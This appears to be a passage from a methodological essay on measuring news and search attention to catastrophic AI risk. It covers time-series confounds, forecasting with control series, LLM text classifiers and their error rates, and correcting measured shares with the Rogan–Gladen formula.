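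The experiments are better evidence than the search data about how readers think, but they measure a different outcome. Participants could rate every danger as serious, whereas a front page has limited space and a reader has limited time. They also saw the headlines only once. *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, includes the statement that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That is too strong for institutions, which the experiments did not cover. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Testing that version of the claim still requires trace data, and methods that can handle the flaws in those data.

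### Series that rise together

Any two series that grow over the same years will be correlated, whether or not they have anything to do with each other. In this invented example, both double in six months:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI articles | 100 | 120 | 130 | 160 | 170 | 200 |
| Risk articles | 10 | 11 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

The correlation between the two rows is 0.96, but the correlation between their monthly increases is −0.88. AI articles increased by 20, 10, 30, 10 and 30, and risk articles by 1, 3, 1, 4 and 1, so risk coverage grew least in the months when AI coverage grew most.

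Analysts therefore often regress changes on changes, which they call differencing:

ln(R_t) − ln(R_t−1) = c + b × [ln(A_t) − ln(A_t−1)] + u_t

Differencing removes the shared trend but adds noise, because the change between two noisy values is noisier than either one. If random variation in weekly searches for a rare phrase is 20%, random variation in the weekly change is about 28%. Differencing can also miss slow effects, such as a new audience that takes a year to move from chatbots to books about extinction. Using monthly data, or a model that includes AI coverage from earlier weeks, reduces both problems.

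Even without a trend, one week usually resembles the next, so 100 weeks contain less information than 100 independent observations. Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues warn in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models* (2015) that models which ignore this produce intervals that are too narrow. Grunewald's post doesn't mention differencing or a correction for autocorrelation. If the correlation from one period to the next were 0.7 in both the existential-risk series (after adjustment for AI interest) and the residuals, his intervals should be about 1.7 times as wide. Only Bender's interval would then exclude zero, and the apparent distraction from copyright and AI ethics could be due to chance.

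A good safeguard is to run the same model at placebo dates, when nothing happened. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) did this for 66 dates. For several groups of Reddit communities, the model estimated changes in activity at the placebo dates that were just as large as the apparent changes after ChatGPT's release. Activity in communities devoted to curiosity, for instance, had been declining steeply for years.

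*Coupled-NeuralHP* found something similar in data on AI patents and searches. It scored 12 possible break points in 2022, four in months with AI milestones and eight in placebo months. February, a placebo month, scored highest, and the month of ChatGPT's release came 11th. Interest in AI surged after that release, so the result mainly shows how poorly such a test can perform with only 24 months of data around each date.

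Testing many outcomes also increases the risk of false positives. *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025) fitted 350 regressions, one for each of 175 headline features at each of two product launches. At the usual 5% threshold, about 17 or 18 would show a lasting change by chance. The study therefore also fitted models with control dates from before either product existed.

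### When the control absorbs the effect

Adjusting for general interest in AI is correct only if news about catastrophic risk does not itself raise that interest. Otherwise, it produces what statisticians call over-adjustment. In the earlier example of a scientist's warning, risk articles rose from 10 to 20 and all AI articles from 100 to 140, including 30 more about the scientist's company. With a coefficient of one, the model predicts 14 risk articles and estimates the warning's effect as 6 articles, although the warning caused 10.

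Leaving the risk articles out of the control series helps only slightly, because the series still includes the 30 articles about the company, which the warning also caused. Other AI articles rose from 90 to 120, so the model now predicts 13.3 risk articles without the warning and estimates that the warning added 6.7.

Over-adjustment can also create a negative relationship between two unrelated subjects. Suppose weekly interest in AI is the sum of interest in extinction, interest in copyright and interest in everything else, and that these three vary independently with the same variance. If two weeks have the same total, the week with more interest in extinction must have less interest in the other two combined, and so on average less interest in copyright. In a regression that controls for the total, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in extinction would be associated with a fall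 of 0.5 standard deviations in interest in copyright.

This could also explain Grunewald's −0.3. His model assumes that interest in existential risk does not affect interest in AI, which is doubtful for a spring when famous scientists' warnings were front-page news. The distortion is probably weaker than in the example, because AI accounts for only part of the searches about copyright.

*Journalists, Emotions, and the Introduction of Generative AI Chatbots* (2024) shows how much a control can change a result. It compared journalists' tweets before and after ChatGPT's launch and at first found no significant change in negative emotion. After adjusting for daily American searches for "chatgpt", it found a significant increase. Hardly anyone searched for that word before the launch, so the adjusted estimate compares tweets from before the launch with tweets from an imaginary period in which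 ChatGPT existed but almost nobody looked it up. The adjusted estimate therefore measures something different from the unadjusted one and is not simply a better version of it.

### When the control is noisy

A poor measure of general AI attention has the opposite fault and removes too little. In a regression with one control, random error in that control shrinks the coefficient:

estimated b = true b × (variance of true attention ÷ variance of measured attention)

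If a fifth of the variance in measured AI attention is noise, a true coefficient of 1 is estimated as 0.8. If AI attention then grew sixfold, the model would predict only a 4.2-fold rise in risk articles. Risk coverage that kept pace with AI attention would therefore appear 43% higher than predicted.

Noise in the measure of general AI interest also leaves false links between topics. Suppose general interest in AI accounts for half of the variation in searches for extinction and half of the variation in searches for a critic such as Bender, and neither affects the other. The two would have a correlation of 0.5. Adjusting with a perfect measure of AI interest would reduce the estimated effect to zero, but a measure whose variation is one-fifth noise would leave it at 0.17. Part of Grunewald's positive estimates for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League may therefore reflect general interest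 in AI that his control failed to capture. Noise pushes his estimates up and over-adjustment pushes them down, so even an estimate near zero could contain two errors that offset each other.

Combining many search terms gives a steadier control than the single term "AI". The index in *Coupled-NeuralHP* is the main component of searches for 20 terms, including "machine learning", "facial recognition", "self-driving car" and "ChatGPT". None of the 20 refers to catastrophe. A second component, which accounts for 13.1% of the variation, separates the later surge in searches about generative AI and its governance from earlier interest. This suggests that general AI attention has changed in kind as well as in amount, so a model that covers the years before and after ChatGPT's release should include both components.

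### Forecasting from AI topics unrelated to risk

For a single event, the analyst can forecast what would have happened without it. Brodersen and colleagues, who worked at Google, developed a widely available program for this, called CausalImpact. *SPORTSCausal* (2024) writes its model in one line:

y_t = μ_t + τ_t + β′x_t + ε_t

Here y is the series of interest, μ its own trend, τ a seasonal pattern, x a set of control series with weights β, and ε noise. For catastrophic AI risk, the procedure would be:

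1. Choose AI topics that share in general AI attention but that the event should not affect, such as AI chips, driverless cars or medical imaging.
2. Fit the model to data from before the event. The program can start with dozens of candidate controls and gives most of them little or no weight.
3. Feed in what the controls actually did after the event, which produces a forecast of the risk series without the event.
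4. Subtract the forecast from the actual numbers.

Suppose a warning about extinction appears in the same week as a major product launch. Before that week, a newspaper published about 200 articles a week on the control topics and 20 on catastrophic risk. The fitted rule was 10 risk articles plus 5% of the control articles. The next four weeks look like this:

| Week | Control articles | Forecast of risk articles | Actual risk articles | Excess |
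|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 30 | 75 | 45 |
| 2 | 360 | 28 | 46 | 18 |
| 3 | 320 | 26 | 29 | 3 |
| 4 | 300 | 25 | 24 | −1 |
| Total | 1,380 | 109 | 174 | 65 |

A comparison with the earlier 20 a week would attribute 94 extra articles to the warning. According to the forecast, 29 of them came from the general surge in AI coverage and 65 from the warning. If weekly forecasts typically miss by 4 articles and the misses are independent, the 95% interval for the 65 is about 49 to 81. If a miss in the first week persisted for all four weeks, the interval would be about 34 to 96.

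Brodersen and colleagues tested their forecasting method against a randomized experiment. An advertiser had run a six-week campaign in 95 of 190 American market areas, chosen at random from matched pairs, and the conventional analysis estimated that it produced 84,700 extra clicks. With the untreated areas as controls, the forecasting method estimated 88,400. When they replaced those controls with only Google searches related to the advertiser's industry, the estimate was 85,900, or 21% more clicks than expected, with an interval from 12% to 30%. In the areas without advertising, where there should have been no effect, the method estimated a 2% increase that was not statistically significant.

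That is encouraging for anyone who has only search data, but an advertiser is a small part of its industry and cannot change searches about the industry much. A famous warning about AI, by contrast, might raise interest in every AI topic, including chips, which would make the forecast too high and the estimated effect of the warning too small. The method can also miss small effects. In Brodersen and colleagues' simulations with six months of data after the event, it missed a 1% increase about 90% of the time and detected a 25% increase in most cases.

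The method also assumes that the relationship between the controls and the risk series stays the same. ChatGPT's release almost certainly changed it, so a model fitted to 2021 data would predict 2023 poorly. In the simulations, errors grew with the length of the forecast, and grew much faster after a sudden change in the underlying relationship. It is safer to fit the model to recent months and forecast only a few weeks ahead.

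Several studies have used such forecasts to measure AI's effects. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used participation in Australia, India and New Zealand as controls and found no significant change in the number of users after the platform added AI. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used a related method to compare Italy with other countries during its temporary ban on ChatGPT. On April 3, Google searches about VPNs, which can hide a user's location, were 52.2 percentage points above the estimate for Italy without the ban. Comparing countries works better for a national ban than for a warning about extinction, because newspapers everywhere report the warning on the same day.

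*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) is a closer model for research on catastrophic risk because its controls are other words. For each word it studied, it built a comparison series, then measured the monthly gap:

gap = log₁₀(actual frequency) − log₁₀(comparison frequency)

A gap of 0.3 means the word was about twice as common as expected. The study tested whether the gap began to grow faster after ChatGPT's release. It left out words that appeared in fewer than 20 episodes a month on average because their series were too noisy. An analyst could study "extinction" in articles about AI the same way, using words such as "chip" and "robot" as controls.

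By contrast, Trippenbach and colleagues compare searches with events without this adjustment. They report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the warnings of 2023, and that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until stories about suicides linked to chatbots spread in late August 2025. The timing fits their argument that concrete harms mobilize people better than extinction does. But without a control series, their graph cannot separate the suicide stories' contribution to the August rise from that of other AI news. The low values before the rise may also partly reflect how Google Trends scales its index.

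## Classifiers that read each text

A classifier works on the text of each article, so it can remove stories about biased lending and faulty chatbots from a keyword-based count of risk articles. Regression and forecasting adjust the count without re-examining the articles, so those stories stay in it. People can also check a sample of the classifier's decisions.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Write a codebook, which defines the categories and settles borderline cases.
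2. Choose the unit that gets a label: an article, a sentence or a single claim.
3. Have at least two people label the same random sample independently, and measure how well they agree.
4. Instruct or train a program with part of that sample.
5. Compare the program's labels with the human ones on the rest of the sample, separately for each category.
6. Apply the program to all the remaining texts.

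Steps 4 and 5 need separate sets of texts. An analyst who rewords the instructions until the program reproduces the human labels on 200 articles, then tests it on the same 200, will overestimate how well it does on new articles.

### The codebook

In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) propose a codebook format that both people and language models can follow. Each category has a label, a one-sentence definition, notes on what belongs and what doesn't, and examples of both. They tested the format with two small language models on three sets of political texts. Compared with the original codebooks, it raised F1 by 0.02 to 0.14 on two of the sets and made little difference on the third.

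An entry for catastrophic AI risk in this format might look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Label | CATASTROPHE |
| Definition | The text discusses the possibility that AI causes human extinction, mass death or a permanent loss of human control. |
| Also belongs | Misuse on that scale, such as an engineered pandemic; arguments that the danger is exaggerated |
| Does not belong | Job losses, bias, fraud and individual deaths; films and novels, unless the text relates them to real AI; passing mentions |
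| Positive example | "AI could help terrorists design a deadly virus, scientists warn" |
| Negative example | "Driverless car kills pedestrian" |

Several of these choices affect the count. A column that calls extinction talk nonsense should count as attention to the subject but not as alarm about it. Vague warnings, which were so common in Ryazanov and colleagues' sentences, need their own category.

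Bruinsma and colleagues had no such detailed rules for their Swedish opinion pieces. They found it hard to define short-term and long-term risk strictly because the writers were rarely specific, so they relied on an overall assessment of each argument. They also briefly tried Gemma, a language model from Google, and report in a footnote that its risk labels were not reliable, but they give no error figures. The three coders each read different articles, so there is also no measure of how often they agreed. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether the model was poor or whether people would also have disagreed about the categories.

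### Article, sentence or claim

Whole articles are the natural unit for counting coverage, and they keep the context. "It could kill us all" may refer to AI or to an asteroid, and a classifier needs the surrounding text to tell which. But a program can overlook one important paragraph in a long article. Halterman and Keith suspect that length is why training helped their models less with protest reports (median 437 words) than with reports of political violence (median 28 words).

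Sentences are easier to label than articles, but errors add up when an analyst uses sentence labels to count articles. Suppose a program wrongly flags 1% of sentences, and one flagged sentence is enough to count an article. If the errors are independent, an article of 40 sentences that never mentions catastrophe has a 33% chance of being counted. Requiring two flagged sentences lowers that chance to about 6%, but it also excludes articles that mention catastrophe in only one sentence.

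A claim is one statement about one harm, however many sentences it takes up in the article. An article usually contains only a few claims, so errors have fewer chances to accumulate. But a person or another program has to extract the claims first.

### Trained classifiers, embeddings and instructed models

**Trained classifiers** learn the categories from texts that people have already labelled. In Halterman and Keith's tests, training on 20,978 labelled reports of violence in Pakistan raised one model's F1 from 0.53 to 0.82. Training on 4,710 reports of American protests raised it only from 0.65 to 0.72. The gains levelled off after about 10% of the examples, so a smaller set might have been enough. A rare subject still requires a lot of reading. If 3.6% of statements about AI's harms concern extinction, 2,000 labelled statements would contain only about 72 about extinction.

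**Embedding similarity** requires fewer labels. A program converts each text into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The classifier then gives a new text the most common label among, say, its ten nearest labelled neighbours. But texts can be similar for reasons unrelated to the category. "AI will wipe us out" and "AI will not wipe us out" are close together because they share a subject. Confusing the two would distort a count of alarm but not a count of attention, since both are about the risk.

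Allaham and colleagues had a related problem when they used embeddings to group statements about AI's negative impacts. They obtained 565 groups and read two statements from each of the 212 largest. The statements in a group tended to concern the same use of AI but different harms, so a group about medical AI, for example, might mix privacy violations with wrong diagnoses. The researchers dropped this approach and labelled a sample by hand.

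**Instructed language models** receive the codebook and the text in a prompt and return a label. They have become popular because they need no training examples, but the analyst still needs a hand-coded sample to measure how often they are wrong.

Analysts can also combine the methods, for example by finding the labelled texts most similar to a new one and adding them to the prompt. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, found that this raised one model's F1 on the reports from Pakistan from 0.55 to 0.77. But taking the most common label among these similar texts, without any language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement on the two tasks with large gains. An analyst who already has a few thousand labelled texts should try this simpler method first.

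### Sorting 47,731 statements about AI's harms

In their first study, from January 2025, Allaham and colleagues used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to select the articles that described an effect of AI and summarize each negative impact in one sentence. The model then assigned each of the 47,731 resulting statements to one of 32 categories, including "no impact" and "other".

Two of the researchers hand-coded the sample of 1,060 statements, starting from an existing list of risks based on government and company policies. That list had no category for extinction, so they added one, along with 15 others. They agreed very closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97. However, they had revised the definitions while reading these same statements, so outsiders working only from the codebook would probably agree less.

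They then merged the categories into 13 broader ones and compared GPT-4o's labels with their own. These are six of the results:

| Category | Statements, by human label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Existential | 38 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Societal | 299 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Legal and rights-related | 170 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
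| Structure and power | 22 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| No impact | 97 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The macro F1 over all 13 categories was 0.60. It is the plain average of the categories' F1 scores:

macro F1 = (F1 of category 1 + … + F1 of category k) ÷ k

Macro F1 gives each category the same weight, whether it contains 18 statements or 299. A low score such as 0.60 is a poor guide to performance on extinction, which GPT-4o recognized much better than most other subjects. A model can also have a high macro F1 and be unable to recognize one of the categories at all.

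For existential risks, the figures mean that GPT-4o found 36 of the 38 statements and wrongly added 12 others. It therefore counted 48 instead of 38, or 26% too many. Such a count can be corrected if the error rates are known, but with only 38 statements, chance alone leaves a range of about 61% to 85% for precision and 83% to 98% for recall. Obtaining 100 existential statements from a random sample would have required labeling about 2,800 statements.

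The low recall for "no impact" affects every other category. The two researchers judged that 97 of the 1,060 statements described no harm from AI. GPT-4o labeled five of these correctly and classified the other 92 as harms. In the full set, it labeled at most 384 statements "no impact" or "other". If the sample is representative, roughly 4,000 of the 47,731 "negative impacts" describe no harm from AI.

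These figures cover only the third task, so the 95% recall doesn't reflect any articles about extinction that the first two tasks lose. If the filter keeps 90% of such articles, the summaries mention the danger in 96% of those, and the labels are right for 95% of those summaries, the whole chain finds 82% of the articles. Warnings about AI that doesn't exist yet are especially likely to get lost, because both prompts ask about the impacts of "an AI system" or of the system that the article describes. To measure the recall of the whole chain, someone has to read a random sample of the original articles and compare them with the final labels.

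Allaham and colleagues analysed only the six categories with a recall of at least 0.70. One of these was existential risks, which they found in 7.24% of articles with a negative impact. Such a share depends on precision as well as recall, and low precision inflates it. Allaham and colleagues also read the model's mistakes and found that many were plausible alternatives to the human label, but 155 of the 1,060 labels (14.6%) were wrong and irrelevant.

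The existential category is also narrower than catastrophic AI risk. It includes extinction, loss of control and war, but statements about chatbots that help people build biological weapons fall under "content safety", together with hate speech and pornography. Counting all catastrophic risks would require moving those statements to the existential category.

### The wrong definition for "existential_threats"

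Allaham and colleagues printed the prompt for the labelling task in an appendix. The prompt defines "existential_threats" in terms of "potential inequalities in accessing AI technologies" and fairness, accountability and transparency, which is almost the same as its definition of "ethical_impact" one line above. The next appendix, which lists the categories from the human coding, correctly defines existential threats as the extinction of humanity or the collapse of civilization because of AI.

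The mistake may exist only in the appendix, since the results look right, with a recall of 0.95 and examples about human extinction. But GPT-4o might have produced similar results even if it had received the wrong text, because the label "existential_threats" is clear enough without a definition.

Experiments show that models can rely on a label's name in this way. Mishra and colleagues attached each definition to a different label, so a model that followed the codebook would have used the new pairing. On news reports of American protests, a small model followed the definition in 11% of cases and the label's original meaning in 56%. Additional training made models even more likely to use the original meaning and rarely made them follow the definitions more often. These models were much smaller than GPT-4o, so the percentages may not apply to it.

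A good score on a hand-coded sample therefore doesn't prove that the model used the analyst's written definition. The name "existential_threats" matches its intended definition, but a label such as "AI safety" may not. An analyst could define "AI safety" as extinction and loss of control, and a model could still apply it to content moderation and biased hiring software, because people use the phrase for those too.

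Allaham and colleagues could settle the question for their study by reading the 12 statements that GPT-4o wrongly labelled as existential. If many concern unequal access to AI, the model probably received the wrong definition.

Three inexpensive checks would catch such errors before the model labels any articles:

- Save the exact prompt that the program sends, and publish that file instead of a retyped copy.
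- Give the model each definition word for word and ask for its label, as Halterman and Keith recommend. With two nearly identical definitions in the prompt, the confusion is likely to show at once.
- Replace the labels with neutral names such as LABEL_1 and run the sample again. A large fall in accuracy means that the model was relying on the names.

Halterman and Keith also tested whether models obey exclusions. They added a rule that a category does not apply if the text mentions an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to some of the texts. The model should reject the category only when both the rule and the elephant are present. The two small models they tested did poorly. A codebook that excludes passing mentions or science fiction depends on the model following this kind of rule.

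### A perfect score for a category that mixes two subjects

Allaham and colleagues used different categories in their second study, published in the October 2025 proceedings of the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society. GPT-4o again filtered and summarized the articles, this time from six countries, and produced 36,793 statements of negative impacts. The researchers compared the summaries of 50 articles with the originals and found 48 satisfactory. They then labelled 300 statements by hand with the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks.

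GPT-4o did much better than in the first study, with a macro F1 of 0.90. For the category "AI system safety, failures & limitations", F1 was 1.00, so the model's labels matched all the human ones. The sample had only 300 statements, so the model's true accuracy could be somewhat lower. If 30 of them belonged to the category, a perfect result would still be consistent with a true recall of about 90%.

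The larger problem is what the category contains:

| Subcategory in the repository | Category | Catastrophic AI risk? |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | AI system safety | Often |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | AI system safety | Often |
| Lack of capability or robustness | AI system safety | Rarely |
| Lack of transparency | AI system safety | No |
| AI welfare and rights | AI system safety | No |
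| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Malicious actors | Sometimes |

The scheme assigns the same label to a chatbot that gives unreliable answers and an AI that exterminates humanity, but a different label to a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. GPT-4o applied the scheme accurately, but no share calculated from these labels measures attention to catastrophe.

The difference matters in the study's comparison of American news sites. In this category, left-leaning outlets wrote about systems that lack capability or robustness, reporting, for example, that users can easily get around ChatGPT's safeguards. Right-leaning outlets concentrated on dangerous capabilities, extinction and the loss of control over civilization. These are impressions from examples rather than counts, but they show how the merged category could mislead. If 20 of every 100 articles about AI's harms fell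 into it on both sides, but extinction was the subject of 4 of those 20 on the left and 14 on the right, a table of the seven categories would not show that difference.

Comparison with the first study, which used the same news database and period, gives an idea of how much the merged safety category overstates attention to catastrophe. The safety category appeared in 20% of the American articles with a negative impact, while in the first study existential risks appeared in 6.7% of such articles from North America.

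This would have been easy to fix, because GPT-4o chose among the subcategories and the researchers merged them afterwards. They could have published separate results for the first two subcategories and for weapons and mass harm, which would have come much closer to measuring attention to catastrophic AI risk. They would also have needed error figures for each subcategory, since a model can often confuse two subcategories and still always get the merged category right.

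This study's appendix reprints the first study's 32-category prompt, including the wrong definition of "existential_threats", although the main text describes a prompt based on the repository. The researchers therefore probably didn't use the printed prompt. This makes a copying error more likely in the first study too.

### How well newer models label contested concepts

Models newer than GPT-4o are better at this work. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the labelling for 14 political science papers with 13 language models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers, all using the same codebooks. Recent models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other, and much better than the crowd workers did. The disagreements were concentrated in texts that people also labelled differently. Clarifying a vague codebook reduced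 disagreement among both the people and the more capable models.

A classifier's error rate may partly reflect gaps in the codebook. If a model and a coder disagree about a columnist who compares AI to nuclear weapons, the codebook may lack a rule on whether such a comparison counts. Running several models and reading the texts on which they disagree is a quick way to find these gaps.

Agreement among models is weaker evidence that a label is right, because the models may make the same mistakes. *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (2026) labelled French news headlines with three language models and compared the labels with those of two human coders. For "threat framing", the models' average agreement with one another was 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between the two coders was similar, at 0.61, but agreement between models and coders was only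 0.49. The models seem to have applied a similar definition of threat that differed from the coders' definition, so a majority vote among the models would not have corrected the difference.

The choice of definition can matter more than the choice of model. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) compares four or five published definitions for each of six contested concepts, including terrorism, hate speech and fake news. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 labelled the same texts using each definition. As a baseline, the researchers also reworded some definitions without changing their content.

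Switching to a competing definition changed between 2.9% and 61.0% of the labels, depending on the concept and the model. Rewording changed between 1.4% and 22.2%. In every case, switching definitions changed 1.8 to 7.0 times as many labels as rewording did. These models respond to definitions, unlike the small model in Mishra and colleagues' experiment, which was mostly unaffected by them. The tests also differ, since the deliberately mismatched definitions in that experiment contradicted their labels, whereas a competing definition of terrorism still fits the word "terrorism".

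The 61.0% figure is for fake news and should be interpreted with caution. The texts were single sentences, and some definitions required facts about the news outlet that the sentences did not contain. Claude Sonnet 5 gave nearly every text the same label under most of the definitions, so a new definition could change almost all the labels. The same can happen with headlines about AI. "AI pioneer sounds alarm" doesn't reveal whether the alarm is about extinction or jobs, so a codebook should let the model answer that the text is insufficient.

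AI risk has the same kind of rival definitions, although it was not one of the six concepts. Some researchers count only extinction and permanent loss of control, while others also include mass death from misuse. Two teams could use the same model on the same newspapers and report very different shares because only one of them counts articles on engineered pandemics. The fairest solution is to label misuse separately and publish the share both with and without it.

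### When the model or the prompt changes

Small changes to a prompt can alter many labels with little effect on overall accuracy. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on sorting reports of political events into 15 categories. Adding definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases raised macro F1 from 0.46 to 0.63. Listing the categories in reverse order changed 21% of the labels, but accuracy barely moved (62% before, 63% after). Order could also matter for a prompt with 32 categories like the one Allaham and colleagues printed, and running it with the categories in two or three different orders would show how much.

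Changes in individual labels can lead to wrong conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 models to produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks from published studies. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, once with human labels and once with the models' labels. The conclusions differed about 31% of the time with the best models tested and about half the time with small models. Most of the errors were failures to detect real differences. The risk of error ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for classifying ideology and frames with some models. Deciding whether an article presents AI as a threat to humanity is more like classifying ideology and frames.

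These results seem to conflict with the finding that recent models agree with people as well as people agree with each other. Part of the difference is the age of the models, but the two studies also measure different things. A model can label 95% of articles correctly and still produce a false trend if its mistakes are concentrated in one year or one newspaper. Baumann and colleagues found that the risk of a wrong conclusion was unrelated to how well human coders agreed on a task and was highest for differences near the threshold of statistical significance. A threefold rise in coverage of extinction would probably still appear with a different model, but a rise from 3.0% to 3.4% of AI articles might not.

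They also show that a researcher who wanted to cheat could have produced a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where no effect existed, just by choosing among the models and a handful of reworded prompts. A campaign group that tried ten prompts and published the result from the one with the steepest rise would be doing the same thing, perhaps without realizing it. Writing down the model, the prompt and the rule for choosing between them before labelling the full set prevents this.

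For a series that runs over several years, a new model version is the most likely source of trouble. Suppose 10,000 AI articles appear each year and 300 of them are about catastrophic risk. Both the old and the new model find 90% of these, but the old one wrongly flags 1% of the other articles and the new one 3%:

| | Correct articles | Wrong articles | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, old model | 270 | 97 | 367 |
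| Year 2, new model | 270 | 291 | 561 |

Attention to catastrophe seems to rise by 53% although nothing has changed. The analyst should label both years with the same model. If a company has withdrawn the old version, that means relabelling the earlier years with the new one. Halterman and Keith used models with public weights partly because anyone who keeps a copy can repeat the work later. Even with one model, the analyst needs a hand-coded sample from each year, as with a keyword search.

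### Texts that a classifier never sees

A classifier can only label the articles that researchers collect. After selecting suitable news sites, Allaham and colleagues had 163,314 web addresses for their first study, but they could download only 26% of the articles. In their second study, they could download 17.5%. The rest were behind paywalls or no longer online. If paywalled newspapers write more about extinction than free sites do, the measured share of articles about extinction will be too low, however accurate the classifier is. The sample also leaves out articles that the original keyword search missed.

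Search indices and page views contain no text to classify. A classifier could count how many newspaper articles with the phrase "AI safety" in June 2025 were about extinction, but it could not determine what the people who searched for the phrase that month wanted to know.

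## Estimating the true share from an imperfect classifier

A classifier that wrongly flags about 1% of irrelevant texts is accurate by most standards, but those mistakes can still ruin an estimate of a rare category. This table shows what a classifier with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1.2% would report:

| True share | Measured share | Flagged texts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 100% |
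| 1% | 2.1% | 56% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 19% |
| 10% | 10.6% | 10% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 5% |
| 50% | 48.1% | 1% |

Missed texts lower the measured share and wrongly flagged texts raise it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point at which the two errors cancel:

break-even share = false positive rate ÷ (false positive rate + 1 − recall)

For this classifier it is about 19%. Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in roughly 3% of the AI articles they collected, so a classifier like this one would overstate its share.

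### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An analyst who knows the classifier's error rates can calculate the true share from the measured share. Rogan and Gladen published a formula for this in 1978 for medical tests, which have the same problem when a disease is rare. Epidemiologists have since used it to estimate how many people had been infected with the coronavirus, as in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021).

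The flagged texts consist of relevant texts that the classifier found and irrelevant ones that it flagged by mistake:

measured share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (measured share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

In the hand-coded sample from the previous section, GPT-4o flagged 48 of 1,060 statements as existential, including 36 of the 38 that belonged there (a recall of 94.7%) and 12 that did not. The false positive rate is therefore 12 of 1,022, or about 1.2%, and the measured share is 48 of 1,060, or 4.5%. The correction gives

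(4.53% − 1.17%) ÷ (94.7% − 1.17%) = 3.6%

This is exactly 38 of 1,060 because the error rates come from the same statements. The formula is useful for statements nobody has read. If GPT-4o flagged 6% of a new batch and made errors at the same rates, the corrected share would be 5.2%.

The estimate turns negative when the measured share is below the false positive rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to pairs of similar review comments, replaces negative values with zero. That is sensible for a single figure, but in a monthly series it would raise the average because it removes errors in only one direction. An analyst should therefore average the monthly estimates, including the negative ones, before replacing any negative result with zero.

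The correction is also useless if the classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) encountered this limitation with an automatic checker of AI agents that missed about four in five problems. When such a checker reports zero, no formula can show whether the true number is zero or large.

### Why growth looks too small

Suppose the share of AI coverage that concerns catastrophic risk rises from 1% to 10% and the classifier's error rates stay the same. The measured share rises from about 2.1% to 10.6%, so a tenfold increase looks fivefold. This happens because false positives add slightly more than one percentage point in both periods, which roughly doubles the 1% share but has little effect on the 10% share.

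The increase in percentage points is much closer to the truth, at 8.4 instead of 9, because most of the false positives cancel in the subtraction:

measured change = true change × (recall − false positive rate)

Anyone who has to publish an uncorrected series should therefore report changes in points and avoid statements such as "coverage grew fivefold".

In this example, precision rises from 44% to 90% because relevant texts become more common, even though the classifier has not improved. Multiplying the later period's measured share of 10.6% by the earlier period's precision would give 4.7%, less than half the true share. The formula uses recall and the false positive rate because they don't depend on how common the category is.

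### Error rates for statements do not fit articles

GPT-4o's error rates apply to single statements, but the 7.24% that Allaham and colleagues published is a share of articles. Putting that figure into the formula with those error rates gives 6.5%, which has no clear meaning.

An article in their data contained about three statements on average, and one wrongly flagged statement is enough to count the whole article. If the mistakes were scattered at random, about 3.5% of articles that don't mention existential risk would be counted, and the corrected share would be about 4.1%. If every mistake were in an article that also contained a real warning of extinction, no article would be counted wrongly, and the true share would be at least 7.2%. Only hand-coding whole articles can show where the true share falls between these figures. *Catching One in Five* had a similar mismatch between its units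 and treats its corrected figures as rough orders of magnitude.

### New error rates for each period

The hand-coded sample does not need to contain the same share of relevant texts as the archive. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if recall and the false positive rate are the same in both. Error rates measured once can therefore be used for ten years of news if they stay the same over that period.

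Changes in vocabulary, such as "superintelligence" becoming a brand, can make a classifier's old error rates wrong. Suppose the true share stays at 1%, but new uses of such words double the false positive rate from 1.2% to 2.4%. The measured share rises from 2.1% to 3.3%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives 2.3%. Attention to catastrophe would then seem to have more than doubled, even though the true share had not changed.

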